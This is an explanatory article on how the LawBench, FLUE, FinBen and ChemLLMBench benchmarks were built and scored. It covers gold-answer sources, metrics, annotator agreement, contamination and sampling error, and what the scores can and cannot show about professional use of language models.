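# How the benchmarks LawBench, FLUE, FinBen and ChemLLMBench were built, and what their scores say about professional use

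## What the four benchmarks are and how a benchmark score is made

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, so it can write answers to questions. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with correct answers and scoring rules. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers often take the scores as a guide to what the model could do at work.

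LawBench, FLUE, FinBen and ChemLLMBench are benchmarks for specialist fields. Shah, Chawla and colleagues (2022) introduced the earliest, FLUE, in *When FLUE Meets FLANG*. They modelled it on GLUE, a collection of general English-language tests, but made it specific to finance because financial English has its own meanings. For example, "The crude oil prices are going up" is bad news for the markets, although it contains no conventionally negative word. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LawBench for Chinese law. Judges in China's civil-law system ground their decisions in statutes and rely far less on precedent than American judges do, so a test of American law exercises different skills. Fei, Shen and colleagues also distrusted bar exams as a test because they are "not always representative of the actual use-cases".

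In *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) found only scattered case studies and built ChemLLMBench to replace them with a systematic comparison. In finance, FinBen followed FLUE because FLUE was narrow. *PIXIU* (2023), another finance benchmark, had already criticised FLUE for leaving out prediction tasks such as forecasting share prices. Xie, Han and colleagues (2024) went further in *FinBen*, adding credit scoring, fraud detection and simulated trading.

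| Benchmark | Year | Authors' institutions | Language or legal system | Tasks | Source of the gold (correct) answers | Best result at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUE | 2022 | Georgia Tech, JPMorgan AI Research, Stanford | English | 5 | Human labels on financial text | FLANG-ELECTRA, the makers' own model: 0.919 accuracy on the sentiment of financial news |
| LawBench | 2023 | Nanjing University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two others | Chinese; law of the People's Republic of China | 20 | Exam questions, competition data, court judgments, statutes, legal websites | GPT-4: average of 52.35 out of 100 |
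| ChemLLMBench | 2023 | University of Notre Dame | English, with molecules written as text | 8 | Chemical databases and reaction records | GPT-4: average rank of 1.25 among five models |
| FinBen | 2024 | The Fin AI, Wuhan University, University of Manchester and ten others | English | 24 | Labels from earlier datasets, market prices, customer records | No overall average; GPT-4 led in extracting information and simulated trading, Gemini in summarising and forecasting |

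The results in the last column have different units, so readers can't use them to rank the four fields by difficulty, and how each result was produced matters more than its size.

### From a court record to a score

LawBench's fact-based article prediction task shows the steps. Fei and colleagues sampled 500 Chinese criminal judgments from a dataset called CAIL2018. In one case, prosecutors in Gongzhuling, Jilin province, alleged that a Mr Zhang had applied for a credit card in June 2014, owed 14,974.52 yuan by August, and went more than three months without repaying, although the bank tried twice to collect. The charge was fraud. The gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct, is Article 196 of the Criminal Law.

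The prompt, the text the model receives, contains these facts, the charge, and an instruction to give only the article numbers between a pair of markers. Suppose a model names Article 196, on credit card fraud, and Article 266, on fraud in general. The next step is answer extraction, which uses rules to pull a gradable answer out of the model's free text. For this task, a script splits the text at the Chinese list comma, converts Chinese numerals to digits and keeps the first number in each piece, which leaves 196 and 266. The script compares these with the gold answer, finds one right article and one wrong one, and gives the item an F1 score of 0.67 (the formula is below).

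The task score is the average over the 500 cases, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 52.47 out of 100. LawBench's overall score is the simple average of its twenty task scores. That average combines shares of right answers with measures of text overlap and of the distance between predicted and actual prison terms, so GPT-4's overall score of 52.35 does not mean that it answered 52% of the questions correctly.

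A LawBench score partly measures how well a model follows instructions, because the extraction step can miss a correct answer. Suppose the model had first repeated the date of Mr Zhang's application and only then named Article 196. The published rule would extract 2014, the first number in that stretch of text, and the correct answer would earn nothing. The LawBench paper acknowledges that its hand-written rules sometimes fail to match. It also reports an abstention rate, the share of outputs from which the script could extract no answer, either because the model refused or because it ignored the format.

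Guo and colleagues ranked five models on each chemistry task and averaged the ranks to give each model a single number. This avoids combining scores in different units, but an average rank doesn't show how far apart the models were or how well any of them did. For example, GPT-4 ranked first at translating between different ways of naming a molecule, a task on which the highest accuracy was 8%.

### Accuracy, F1, MCC and ROUGE-L

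Most of the scores in the four benchmarks come from a few formulas. For example, a model might check 100 card transactions, 10 of them fraudulent, and flag 8 as fraud. If 6 of those 8 are fraudulent, the model has found 6 frauds (true positives, TP), raised 2 false alarms (false positives, FP), missed 4 frauds (false negatives, FN) and correctly passed 88 honest transactions (true negatives, TN).

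Accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items = (6 + 88) / 100 = 0.94

That score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never flags anything would score 0.90. When one answer is rare, accuracy makes a model look better than it is.

F1 ignores the easy negatives. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that were right, with recall, the share of right cases that the model flagged:

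precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 6/8 = 0.75

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 6/10 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or only the most obvious case. In the court example, precision was 0.5 and recall was 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.67.

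The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here the MCC is (528 − 8) / √(8 × 10 × 90 × 92), or about 0.64. For the program that never flags anything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention. That makes MCC useful for credit and fraud data, and Xie and colleagues found models that put every customer in the same class and so scored 0.

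ROUGE-L is for written answers. It rests on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's text and the gold text, with other words allowed in between. Write L for the length of that sequence:

precision = L / words in the model's text

recall = L / words in the gold text

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L scores an answer by the words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "the contract is void" and the model writes "the contract is not void", they share four words, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4, and ROUGE-L is 0.89, although the model's answer means the opposite. A correct paraphrase in different words can score close to zero. Fei and colleagues used ROUGE-L for LawBench's generation tasks "for convenience", and concede that it cannot fully reflect human judgement of an answer's quality.

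### What a model has seen before the test

The same model can get quite different scores on the same items, depending on what help it had. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two phases of training in *LLMs4All*. In pre-training, a model learns from huge amounts of raw text by predicting hidden or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on examples of a particular task or field.

A zero-shot test gives the model an instruction and a question, with no worked examples. A few-shot test adds a few worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's internal settings. The ChemLLMBench team used between four and twenty examples, depending on the task, and these prompts beat zero-shot prompts on every task. On LawBench, adding one example raised GPT-4's average from 52.35 to 53.85 but lowered that of Fuzi-Mingcha, a model fine-tuned on Chinese legal text, from 33.05 to 28.78.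 Fei and colleagues suspect that Fuzi-Mingcha's narrow legal training had weakened its ability to follow instructions.

FLUE fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it. For sentiment in financial news, the models trained on 3,488 labelled sentences and were tested on 969 others, where FLANG-ELECTRA reached an accuracy of 0.919. FinBen reuses the same collection of sentences and lists GPT-4 at 0.76. FLANG-ELECTRA is a small model, with about 110 million parameters, but it had trained on sentences labelled under the same scheme as the test, while GPT-4 worked from a prompt. The comparison is useful for choosing a tool for that one task, but it is a poor guide to which model understands finance better.

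Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated test measures memory instead of ability. On LawBench's reading comprehension task, Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.59, while no other model reached 65, and its results on other tasks were mostly weak. LawBench's makers suspect contamination because of this pattern. They did not search the training data, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

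All four benchmarks draw mostly on public data, and LawBench lists leakage among its limitations. A model trained after a benchmark's release may have had the questions and answers in its training data, so a high score from a recent model is harder to interpret than the same score would have been in the year of publication. Training on the source material is not always a problem, since one LawBench task tests memory of the statute by requiring the model to recite an article of law by its number.

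### Sampling error

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the questions that its makers might have used, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. For an accuracy of p on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5, at about 10 percentage points for 100 items and 4.4 points for 500. ChemLLMBench uses 100 test items per task, so a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. Guo and colleagues ran each test five times, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's output but not the uncertainty from the choice of items.

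Many LawBench tasks have 500 items. GPT-4 scored 44.0 and ChatGPT 41.2 at sorting legal enquiries into topics, a gap that could be due to chance in which questions were chosen. On multiple-choice questions about basic legal knowledge they scored 55.2 and 36.0, a gap too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Both models answered the same items, so the published model outputs could be used for a more precise comparison that counts the items only one model got right.

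The formula applies to accuracy. For averages of F1 or ROUGE-L, the margin is calculated from the spread of the item scores instead. Neither margin covers errors from wrong gold answers, clumsy prompts or contamination, and adding more items of the same kind does not reduce those errors.

### Four claims that a reader might draw from a score

A benchmark score can be precise and still have low construct validity, a term from psychological and educational testing for the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The name of LawBench's consultation task suggests skill in advising the public, but the score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's reply and an answer from a legal advice website. Sound advice in different words scores badly, so a low score is weak evidence of bad advice.

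Readers tend to confuse four claims about a high score, and each needs its own evidence. One is that the model knows the field. Supporting this claim requires correct gold answers, uncontaminated training data and items that cover the field, and coverage is always partial. LawBench omits the search for similar past cases, because the documents were too long for most models of 2023. FLUE omits summarising, for lack of large labelled datasets. A high average on either benchmark therefore doesn't measure the skill it omits.

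These benchmarks best support the more modest claim that one model ranks above another. For that claim to hold, both models must be tested on the same items under the same prompting conditions, and the gap between their scores must be wider than sampling error.

Claiming that a model matches a professional requires testing professionals on the same items, with a stated amount of time and stated tools. The four benchmark papers compare models with one another and, in finance and chemistry, with older statistical or machine-learning methods. Without a human score, a result such as 52.35 doesn't show how close a model is to a professional. Lawyers might score 95 on the multiple-choice questions and still do poorly on ROUGE-L, because they too would word their answers differently from the reference answers.

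The last claim is that the model is safe to rely on. Evidence for it has to cover which errors the model makes, how much harm they do and whether the person using the output would notice them. An average score shows none of this. In LawBench's average, correcting the spelling of a legal document counts as much as identifying the statute that applies to a crime. Fei and colleagues concluded from their scores that the models of 2023 were far from usable and reliable in legal work. Low scores support a negative conclusion better than high scores would support a positive one, because a professional needs all the skills the work involves and a test samples only some of them. But the conclusion still depends on the quality of the metrics, and some of LawBench's lowest scores come from ROUGE-L.

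## FLUE: financial text labelled by human readers

Shah and colleagues released FLUE in 2022, when researchers still routinely fine-tuned a model on each task before testing it. Each dataset therefore has a training set, a small validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. FLUE has five tasks but six datasets because it measures sentiment in two ways.

| Task and dataset | Text | Items (of which test) | Gold answer | Metric |
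|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in three classes (Financial PhraseBank) | Sentences from news about companies listed in Helsinki | 4,845 (969) | Positive, negative or neutral | Accuracy |
| Sentiment on a scale (FiQA) | Financial headlines and microblog posts | 1,173 (234) | A number from −1 to 1 | Mean squared error |
| News headlines (Headlines) | Headlines about gold, 2000 to 2019 | 11,412 (2,282) | Nine yes-or-no labels | Average F1 |
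| Named entities | Loan agreements filed with the US securities regulator | 1,466 (302) | Names of persons, organisations, places and others | F1 |
| Structure boundaries (FinSBD-3) | Financial documents | 756 (131) | Where sentences, lists, tables and other parts begin and end | F1 |
| Question answering (FiQA) | Questions about finance that call for opinions | 6,640 (333) | The relevant answers | nDCG |

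Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the model's number and the gold number, so lower is better. In the question-answering task the model doesn't write anything. It ranks existing answers, and nDCG rewards it for putting the relevant ones near the top:

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible ranking

Here i is a position in the ranking and, in the simplest case, relᵢ is 1 if the answer there is relevant and 0 if not. If a question has only one relevant answer, the model scores 1 if it ranks that answer first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third.

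All six datasets in FLUE are older than FLUE itself, although Shah and colleagues speak of "new benchmarks" in their abstract. Three come from research papers, two from a 2018 competition called FiQA and one from a 2021 workshop. Shah and colleagues chose them, got permission from their makers and ran a common set of models on them. The quality of FLUE's gold answers therefore depends on how the earlier teams labelled the data.

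### The Financial PhraseBank

Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, set out to improve on programs that judged financial news by counting positive and negative words. The word "profit" is neutral by itself, and the sentiment depends on whether the profit rises or falls. The researchers gathered English-language news about every company on the Helsinki stock exchange, drew 10,000 articles at random and discarded sentences without a term from their financial word list. They then sampled about 5,000 of the remaining 53,400 sentences.

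Three researchers and thirteen master's students, most of them in finance, accounting or economics, labelled the sample. After a round of practice, they had a month to label about 1,500 sentences each, which gave every sentence between five and eight labels. They had to judge, as an investor would, whether the news might raise the share price, lower it or make no difference. They could use only what the sentence stated, not speculation or what they already knew about the company. News that was good or bad but financially irrelevant counted as neutral. The gold answer is what the majority of these readers thought might happen to the share price. Malo and colleagues didn't check the labels against actual prices.

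Malo and colleagues measured agreement by having all sixteen annotators label the same 150 sentences and counting how often each pair chose the same label. The average was 74.9%. Pairs agreed 98.7% of the time when distinguishing positive from negative and 94.2% for negative from neutral, but only 75.2% for positive from neutral. Companies often describe themselves in flattering terms, which Malo and colleagues call "company glitter", and readers differ on how much of it is news.

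One of their examples is a sentence about a company called ESL Shipping. It reports that a long-standing partnership helps both parties develop their operations and gives ESL Shipping a chance to modernise its ships and become more efficient. One annotator can reason that a more efficient company earns more, that higher earnings raise the share price, and that the sentence is therefore positive. Another can follow the same instructions and choose neutral because the sentence contains no amount, date or commitment. If five of eight annotators choose positive, the gold answer is positive, and a model that answers "neutral" gets no credit, although three of them chose neutral too.

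Malo and colleagues published four versions of the dataset, each with a different threshold for agreement. They tested their own model, which combined the financial word list with a simple statistical classifier, on all four:

| Share of annotators who agreed | Sentences | F1, positive | F1, neutral | F1, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,259 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.813 |
| More than 75% | 3,448 | 0.674 | 0.833 | 0.780 |
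| More than 66% | 4,211 | 0.691 | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| More than 50% | 4,840 | 0.585 | 0.784 | 0.743 |

The annotators were unanimous on fewer than half of the sentences. Malo and colleagues concluded that the level of agreement made little difference to performance, but on positive sentences the F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.585. Dropping disputed sentences makes the test easier, mainly because it removes borderline cases between positive and neutral. FLUE has 4,845 sentences, almost exactly as many as the most inclusive version, so its test includes sentences like the five-to-three example. PhraseBank scores from studies that used only the unanimous sentences are not comparable with FLUE scores.

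Malo and colleagues don't report how often a single annotator matched the majority, but a crude estimate is possible. Suppose each annotator picks the majority label with probability p, and everyone who misses it picks the same alternative. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and setting this equal to 0.749 gives p ≈ 0.85. On this estimate FLANG-ELECTRA, with an accuracy of 0.919, matches the majority more often than a typical annotator does. It doesn't necessarily read financial news better than they do, because it was trained on 3,488 of the majority labels and could have learned from them how this group distinguished news from promotional language.

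### Gold headlines and loan agreements

The headlines task requires less interpretation. Sinha and Khandait (2020), in *Impact of News on the Commodity Market*, had three subject experts answer nine yes-or-no questions about each headline. The questions cover whether the headline is about the price of gold; whether the price is going up, going down or staying level; whether the headline is about past or future prices; whether it reports other past or future news; and whether it compares gold with another asset. For example, "Gold prices to trade higher today: Angel Commodities" gets a yes for price, price up and future price, and a no for the other six.

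The experts worked independently, looked only at the headline, and resolved disagreements by consensus. Sinha and Khandait measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was above 0.85 for all nine labels. The experts probably agreed so strongly because they had to report what a headline stated, whereas the PhraseBank annotators had to guess how investors would react.

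This dataset's weakness is that some labels are very rare. Only 82 of the 11,412 headlines report future news other than prices. On that label, Shah and colleagues give BERT, a small general-purpose language model, an F1 of 0.989. They don't explain how they averaged F1 over the yes and no answers. If they weighted each answer by how often it occurs, a program that always answered no would also score about 0.989 while missing all 82 headlines.

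The labels on the loan agreements are questionable. Salinas Alvarado, Verspoor and Baldwin (2015) wanted to help banks extract information from contracts, which bank staff did by hand. For *Domain Adaption of Named Entity Recognition to Support Credit Risk Assessment*, they picked eight agreements at random, totalling 54,256 words, and marked the names of persons, organisations, places and miscellaneous entities, using categories from an older collection of news stories. They report no measure of agreement between annotators, and they used a script to label every occurrence of "lender" and "borrower" as a person.

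The parties to a corporate loan are usually not people. One agreement in the dataset is a 2007 loan between two companies, Silicium de Provence and Evergreen Solar. The gold answers label both the lender and the borrower as persons in a clause where each warrants that it is a duly incorporated company. In the same agreement, they also label the law firm Herbert Smith as a person and, in a mention of the *Wall Street Journal*, "Wall Street" as a place.

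The automatic rule matters for the scores because these two words are so common in contracts. When Salinas Alvarado and colleagues tested a model on three agreements held out of training, 216 of the 318 labelled cases were persons. The model found 94% of the persons, 51% of the places and 29% of the organisations, but its overall F1 was still 0.80. A model can probably get much of its F1 on this dataset by recognising those two words.

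### FLANG and its baselines

Shah and colleagues released FLUE together with FLANG, a family of finance models they had trained. The two main models start from BERT and the similar ELECTRA. Shah and colleagues continued pre-training both on company filings, earnings call transcripts, analyst reports and financial news. When hiding words for the models to predict, they chose financial terms more often than other words, using a dictionary of more than 8,200 terms that they had compiled. In a later stage they also hid whole phrases, such as "margin call". For FLANG-ELECTRA they added an exercise in which the model reconstructs a hidden stretch of text from the words on either side.

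After fine-tuning on each task, the models scored as follows:

| Dataset (metric) | BERT | FLANG-BERT | ELECTRA | FLANG-ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank (accuracy) | 0.856 | 0.912 | 0.881 | 0.919 |
| FiQA sentiment (mean squared error, lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Headlines (average F1) | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.98 |
| Named entities (F1) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
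| Structure boundaries (F1) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| FiQA questions (nDCG) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Financial training helped most on tasks whose wording is specific to finance. It helped less with named entities and structure boundaries, and Shah and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on general features of language. On named entities, Salinas Alvarado and colleagues had already reached an F1 of 0.83 with a statistical method in 2015.

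Most of the gain on PhraseBank came from training on extra financial text, which alone raised ELECTRA's accuracy from 88.1% to 91.1%. Adding the paper's new ideas, the special treatment of financial terms and the reconstruction exercise, raised it to 91.9%. With 969 test sentences, the margin of sampling error is about 1.7 points. The margin for a difference between two models on the same sentences is usually narrower, but 0.8 points is still weak evidence for the new ideas.

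Shah and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures for rating sentiment on a scale. In their summary of all tasks, FLANG-ELECTRA cuts ELECTRA's error from 0.066 to 0.034, about half. In their detailed results for this task, the error falls from 0.046 to 0.039, or 15%. They don't explain the discrepancy, and the test has only 234 items.

Shah and colleagues chose the FLUE datasets, fine-tuned the competing models and built FLANG, so the most useful comparisons are between versions of the same model that differ in one respect, such as ELECTRA with and without financial text. The claim that FLANG is the best finance model is harder to judge. Shah and colleagues did report results that went against their main models. For instance, SpanBERT, another small model, scored 0.57 on the FiQA questions after the same financial training, which is better than FLANG-ELECTRA. A public leaderboard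 would have let other teams enter their own models under the same rules, but in March 2026 the leaderboard section of their project page still contained only the words "Coming soon!"

### Later use of the datasets

Other teams used the datasets but changed how models were tested. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four of FLUE's six datasets. Bloomberg gave the model prompts with a few worked examples instead of fine-tuning it. It also made its own split of the PhraseBank and replaced accuracy with an F1 score weighted by the frequency of each label. BloombergGPT scored 51 out of 100 on the PhraseBank, ahead of the three other large models in the comparison. However, about 59% of the sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score about 44 on this metric. BloombergGPT's score, like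 GPT-4's on FinBen, can't be compared with FLANG-ELECTRA's 0.919.

*PIXIU* used the same four datasets in a suite called FLARE. It dropped structure boundaries and the FiQA questions, and added questions about company earnings reports and three datasets on share price movements. Domain experts wrote instructions that turned each labelled item into a prompt. The example prompt for the PhraseBank asks for the sentiment of a statement from a financial news article, without mentioning an investor, the share price or the rule against using outside knowledge. This question is vaguer than the one the annotators answered, which may cause some of a model's errors.

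The team also fine-tuned its own model, FinMA, on these datasets. FinMA beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 at sentiment, headlines and named entities but lost to both on the questions about earnings reports, which require arithmetic. The team built FinMA on LLaMA, a general model, and *PIXIU* attributes the losses to LLaMA's weakness in mathematics. Part of FinMA's lead on the other tasks probably reflects familiarity with labelling conventions. Financial knowledge would not lead a model to mark a corporate borrower as a person, as the labels do, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would. FinBen later reused several of these datasets, along with their labelling conventions.

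*Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (2023) extended the comparison to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and added four proprietary datasets to FLUE's public tasks. Models are less likely to have seen the proprietary data in training. A model that did much worse on it might have memorised answers to the public tasks, though the proprietary tasks could also be harder.

The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but a very high PhraseBank score from one of them would be hard to interpret. On 629 of the 4,840 sentences, two-thirds of the annotators or fewer chose the gold label. A model that scored 99% on the full dataset would have to match the gold label on nearly all of these, and memory of the labels would explain that better than skill at reading the news.

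### What the tasks have in common with financial work

FLUE's tasks resemble jobs in which software sorts or tags text before a person, or another program, uses it. Malo and colleagues had in mind the "robo-readers" that scan news for investors. Sinha and Khandait chose their nine labels after talking to users of their system. They also tested whether the labels carried information about the market. For each day, they took the number of headlines reporting a rise in the gold price, subtracted the number reporting a fall, and divided the result by the number of headlines about price direction. They then checked whether a change in this score predicted the next change in the price.

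The relationship was statistically significant in both years they examined (p = 0.03 and p = 0.002), and they concluded that the news moved the price. Their regression can't rule out that some other event moved both. They also don't report how much of the price change the score explained, so a trader can't judge from their result whether the signal is worth using.

FLUE scores are reasonable evidence about which model a firm should try first for sorting headlines or short news items. The firm would still have to label a few hundred of its own items, because its idea of good news may differ from that of a group of Finnish business students. The scores are weaker evidence about contract work. According to Salinas Alvarado and colleagues, banks need the purpose of a loan, its amount and the value of the collateral. They labelled none of these and left amounts and dates to future work.

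FLUE also has no tasks that test calculation, valuation, forecasting or text generation. The FLARE suite added tasks on arithmetic and share prices, but *CFBenchmark* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese financial text, still lists detecting financial events and summarising risks among the gaps in such suites.

Most FLUE items are also short, often a single sentence or headline, while an analyst can read the whole document and look up the company. One of the PhraseBank annotators reviewed 300 errors made by Malo and colleagues' model and attributed 43% of them at least partly to a need for more context. In a typical case, a company announces a takeover in glowing terms, but whether it creates or destroys value depends on the price, the buyer and the business, which an analyst would want to know before calling the news good or bad.

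## LawBench: how exam questions, competition data and court records became twenty tasks

Like FLUE, LawBench draws mostly on existing material. Similar collections covered European and American law (LexGLUE), South Korean law (LBOX OPEN) and American law (LegalBench), but none covered Chinese law. Because Chinese judges start from the text of a statute, four of LawBench's twenty tasks center on articles of law. The model must recite an article given its number, find the article that fits a court case, find the article that fits a short invented scenario, and predict a prison term with the article's text in the prompt. Fei and colleagues, who built LawBench, hoped that better models would save legal officials time and widen public access to legal help.

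### Three of Bloom's six levels

Fei and colleagues sorted the tasks with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that Benjamin Bloom and his collaborators published in 1956. Its six levels are now remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. LawBench has two tasks for remembering, ten for understanding, eight for applying and none for the top three levels. Lawyers analyse when they look for the weak step in an opponent's argument and create when they draft a contract, so LawBench leaves out much of the profession's harder work.

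Fei and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks involve several abilities, and say they placed each one by its main ability. Some of their published examples don't fit even by that standard. In one understanding task, the model summarises a news report, but the example is about a fire at a company in Shanghai and has no legal content. In one applying task, the model works out how much money a crime involved. The example concerns a defendant who stole 26 chickens from three owners, but the text already gives the gold answer, their total appraised value of 2,094 yuan, so the model only has to copy it. Another applying item is about which language the police in Lhasa should use to interrogate a tourist. The gold answer is Tibetan, and reaching it seems to depend on knowing one rule about official languages in minority regions.

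The order of the levels is also doubtful. Fei and colleagues expected a model to need the lower skills before it could excel at the higher ones, but GPT-4 averaged 35 on remembering and 54 on both understanding and applying. The levels use different mixes of metrics, so these averages cannot show whether the expectation was right.

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes other ways of dividing legal skill. LAiW, another Chinese benchmark, follows the steps of legal reasoning, from retrieving basic information through simple inference to complex application. *LexEval* (2024) has six levels, including logical inference and ethics, and warns that they don't form a linear learning process and that a task can involve several at once. That warning also applies to LawBench, whose levels are better treated as groups of tasks than as successive stages. *Chinese Labor Law Large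 Language Model Benchmark* (2026) considers LawBench a solid test of foundational knowledge but a limited test of depth of reasoning and practical use in court.

### Where the tasks came from

The origin of a task tells a reader more about its gold answers than its level does.

| Origin | Tasks | What the selection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial exam questions (JEC-QA) | Legal knowledge; case analysis | Questions with several right answers |
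| Competition data (CAIL and LAIC) | Proofreading; points of dispute; reading comprehension; names and objects in theft cases; news summaries; matching arguments; sums of money in crimes | Yes-or-no and unanswerable reading questions; longer news reports; less common points of dispute |
| Criminal judgments (CAIL2018) | Article; charge; prison term without the article's text; prison term with it | Cases with several defendants; rare charges; death and life sentences |
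| Research data on events in judgments (LEVEN) | Detecting events; finding the words that signal them | All but the 20 most frequent events; events with several signal words |
| Public websites and code repositories | Reciting articles; finding the article for a scenario; marital disputes; topics of enquiries; legal consultation | Less central laws; all but the 20 most frequent enquiry topics |

CAIL2018 was itself a competition, but its gold answers are real court decisions and raise questions of their own.

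### The exam questions

China's National Judicial Examination certified judges and lawyers. *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) collected 2,700 multiple-choice questions from the 2009 to 2017 exams and 30,371 practice exercises from websites. Removing duplicates left 26,365 questions, so at most about one in ten came from a real exam. LawBench's "exam" tasks therefore probably consist mostly of practice material.

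Each question has four options. Zhong and colleagues labelled 9,761 questions as knowledge-driven, meaning they concern legal concepts, and 16,604 as case analysis. Fei and colleagues used knowledge questions for a remembering task and 500 case questions for an applying task.

In one of the case questions, Bob was born on 27 February 1987. On 27 February 2003, his 16th birthday, he stole cash and a laptop and killed a witness while escaping. The law counts a person as 16 only from the day after the birthday, so Bob was still 15. That made him too young to be convicted of theft, or of robbery on these facts, which leaves intentional homicide. A model that misses the birthday rule will probably choose robbery or theft.

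Zhong and colleagues' analysis partly supports the split between remembering and applying. They judged that 66% of case questions need several steps of inference, against 8% of knowledge questions. However, 36% of the knowledge questions require understanding a concept, which LawBench's scheme would place one level above remembering.

Fei and colleagues dropped the 13,024 questions, out of 26,365, that had more than one right answer, to make answers easier to find in a model's text and, for the case questions, to make the test less difficult. A random guess is right one time in four when one option is correct. When two or more are correct, the candidate must pick the right one of 11 possible combinations. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, one model scored 46% on single-answer questions and 26% on the full mixture, while legal professionals scored 84% and 81%. The deletion therefore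 probably helped weak models much more than it would have helped lawyers.

The real exam was also longer and more varied. In the years JEC-QA covers, it had four papers, one of them written, worth 600 points in total. The standard pass mark was 360 points, or 60%, and about 10% of candidates passed each year. LawBench has no written paper and doesn't use the exam's points, so a model that answers 60% of its questions correctly hasn't passed the exam.

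The human results in JEC-QA are not a baseline for LawBench either, because the participants could read passages that a search program had retrieved from an exam guidebook and from legislation, whereas LawBench's models answered from memory. Legal professionals answered 81% of the questions correctly, and people without legal experience 64%. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how many questions they answered. Candidates in the real exam, nine in ten of whom fail, had no such passages and also had to sit a written paper, so the 64% doesn't show that laypeople could pass it.

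On single-answer knowledge questions, professionals scored 81% and laypeople 77%. On single-answer case questions, professionals scored 87% and laypeople 63%. Legal experience made little difference when the answer could be looked up, but a large difference when the reader had to work through a case. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the search program, which often missed passages that professionals could supply from their own knowledge. Whatever the cause, these results are better evidence for separating the two tasks than Bloom's taxonomy is.

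### Competition data

CAIL is a series of Chinese competitions on AI and law, and LAIC is a similar series. Seven LawBench tasks reuse their data, in addition to the four that use the CAIL2018 judgments. Fei and colleagues mostly had to turn each labelled example into an instruction, a text and a required answer format.

In the task on points of dispute, the model reads both parties' claims and chooses one of 16 categories. In the published example, a father says that his son tricked him into signing a contract to sell his Beijing flat and never paid for it. The son replies that his father signed voluntarily, that he himself paid in full, and that his siblings are now manipulating their confused father. The gold answer is "contract effectiveness". The label is sensible, but it leaves out the dispute over whether the son paid. A lawyer would want the full list of contested points, and a high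 score on this task wouldn't show that a model could produce one.

Fei and colleagues turned another task, matching a claim with the defence argument that contests it, into a choice among five sentences taken from a long record. The model therefore doesn't have to search the whole record for the argument.

Fei and colleagues removed from the reading comprehension data both yes-or-no questions and questions that the document didn't answer. This makes the answers easier to score, but it removes the only items on which the correct response is that the judgment doesn't contain the information. Lawyers need to know when a document doesn't address a point, and a model that always produces a plausible name or date would lose no marks on this test for doing so.

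For the summary task, Fei and colleagues kept only news reports of fewer than 400 words, to fit the length limits of 2023 models. The task on names and objects covers only theft cases and ten types of information, such as victims, stolen items and tools. Fei and colleagues also kept only the 20 most frequent event types from LEVEN, a dataset that marks events such as a sale or an injury in sentences from judgments.

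In the LEVEN task on signal words, the model is given a sentence and the event it contains, and has to find the word that signals the event. Fei and colleagues made the task harder by removing cases where the signal word was identical to the event's name, which a model could have solved by copying. They also removed events with several signal words, which made the remaining items simpler.

*InternLM-Law* (2025), which presents a model trained for Chinese law, addresses some of these gaps by supplementing LawBench's twenty tasks with a harder, human-graded consultation task and a test on very long legal texts.

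### Statutes, websites and questions written by ChatGPT

For the recitation task, Fei and colleagues took the text of laws from China's national law database. Students with a legal background helped them choose 152 laws under five core ones, and they included recent changes such as constitutional amendments. The gold answer is the official text, so annotators cannot disagree about it, but it goes out of date when the legislature amends the law. In *CLaw* (2025), a test of how well models recall Chinese statutes, the best model sometimes gave an outdated version of a law or the wrong article number. If the gold text is also old, a low score could result from either an outdated model or an outdated benchmark.

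In two tasks, the model sorts text from the public into 20 categories. The sentences about marital disputes come from an existing dataset posted on AiStudio, a data-sharing website, and the legal enquiries come from an open-source software project. Fei and colleagues kept the 20 most frequent enquiry topics and took 25 questions on each. Maritime law therefore counts as much as marriage and family law, although a public advice line is unlikely to get equal numbers of both. This makes the score a poor guide to what share of real enquiries the model would send to the right place.

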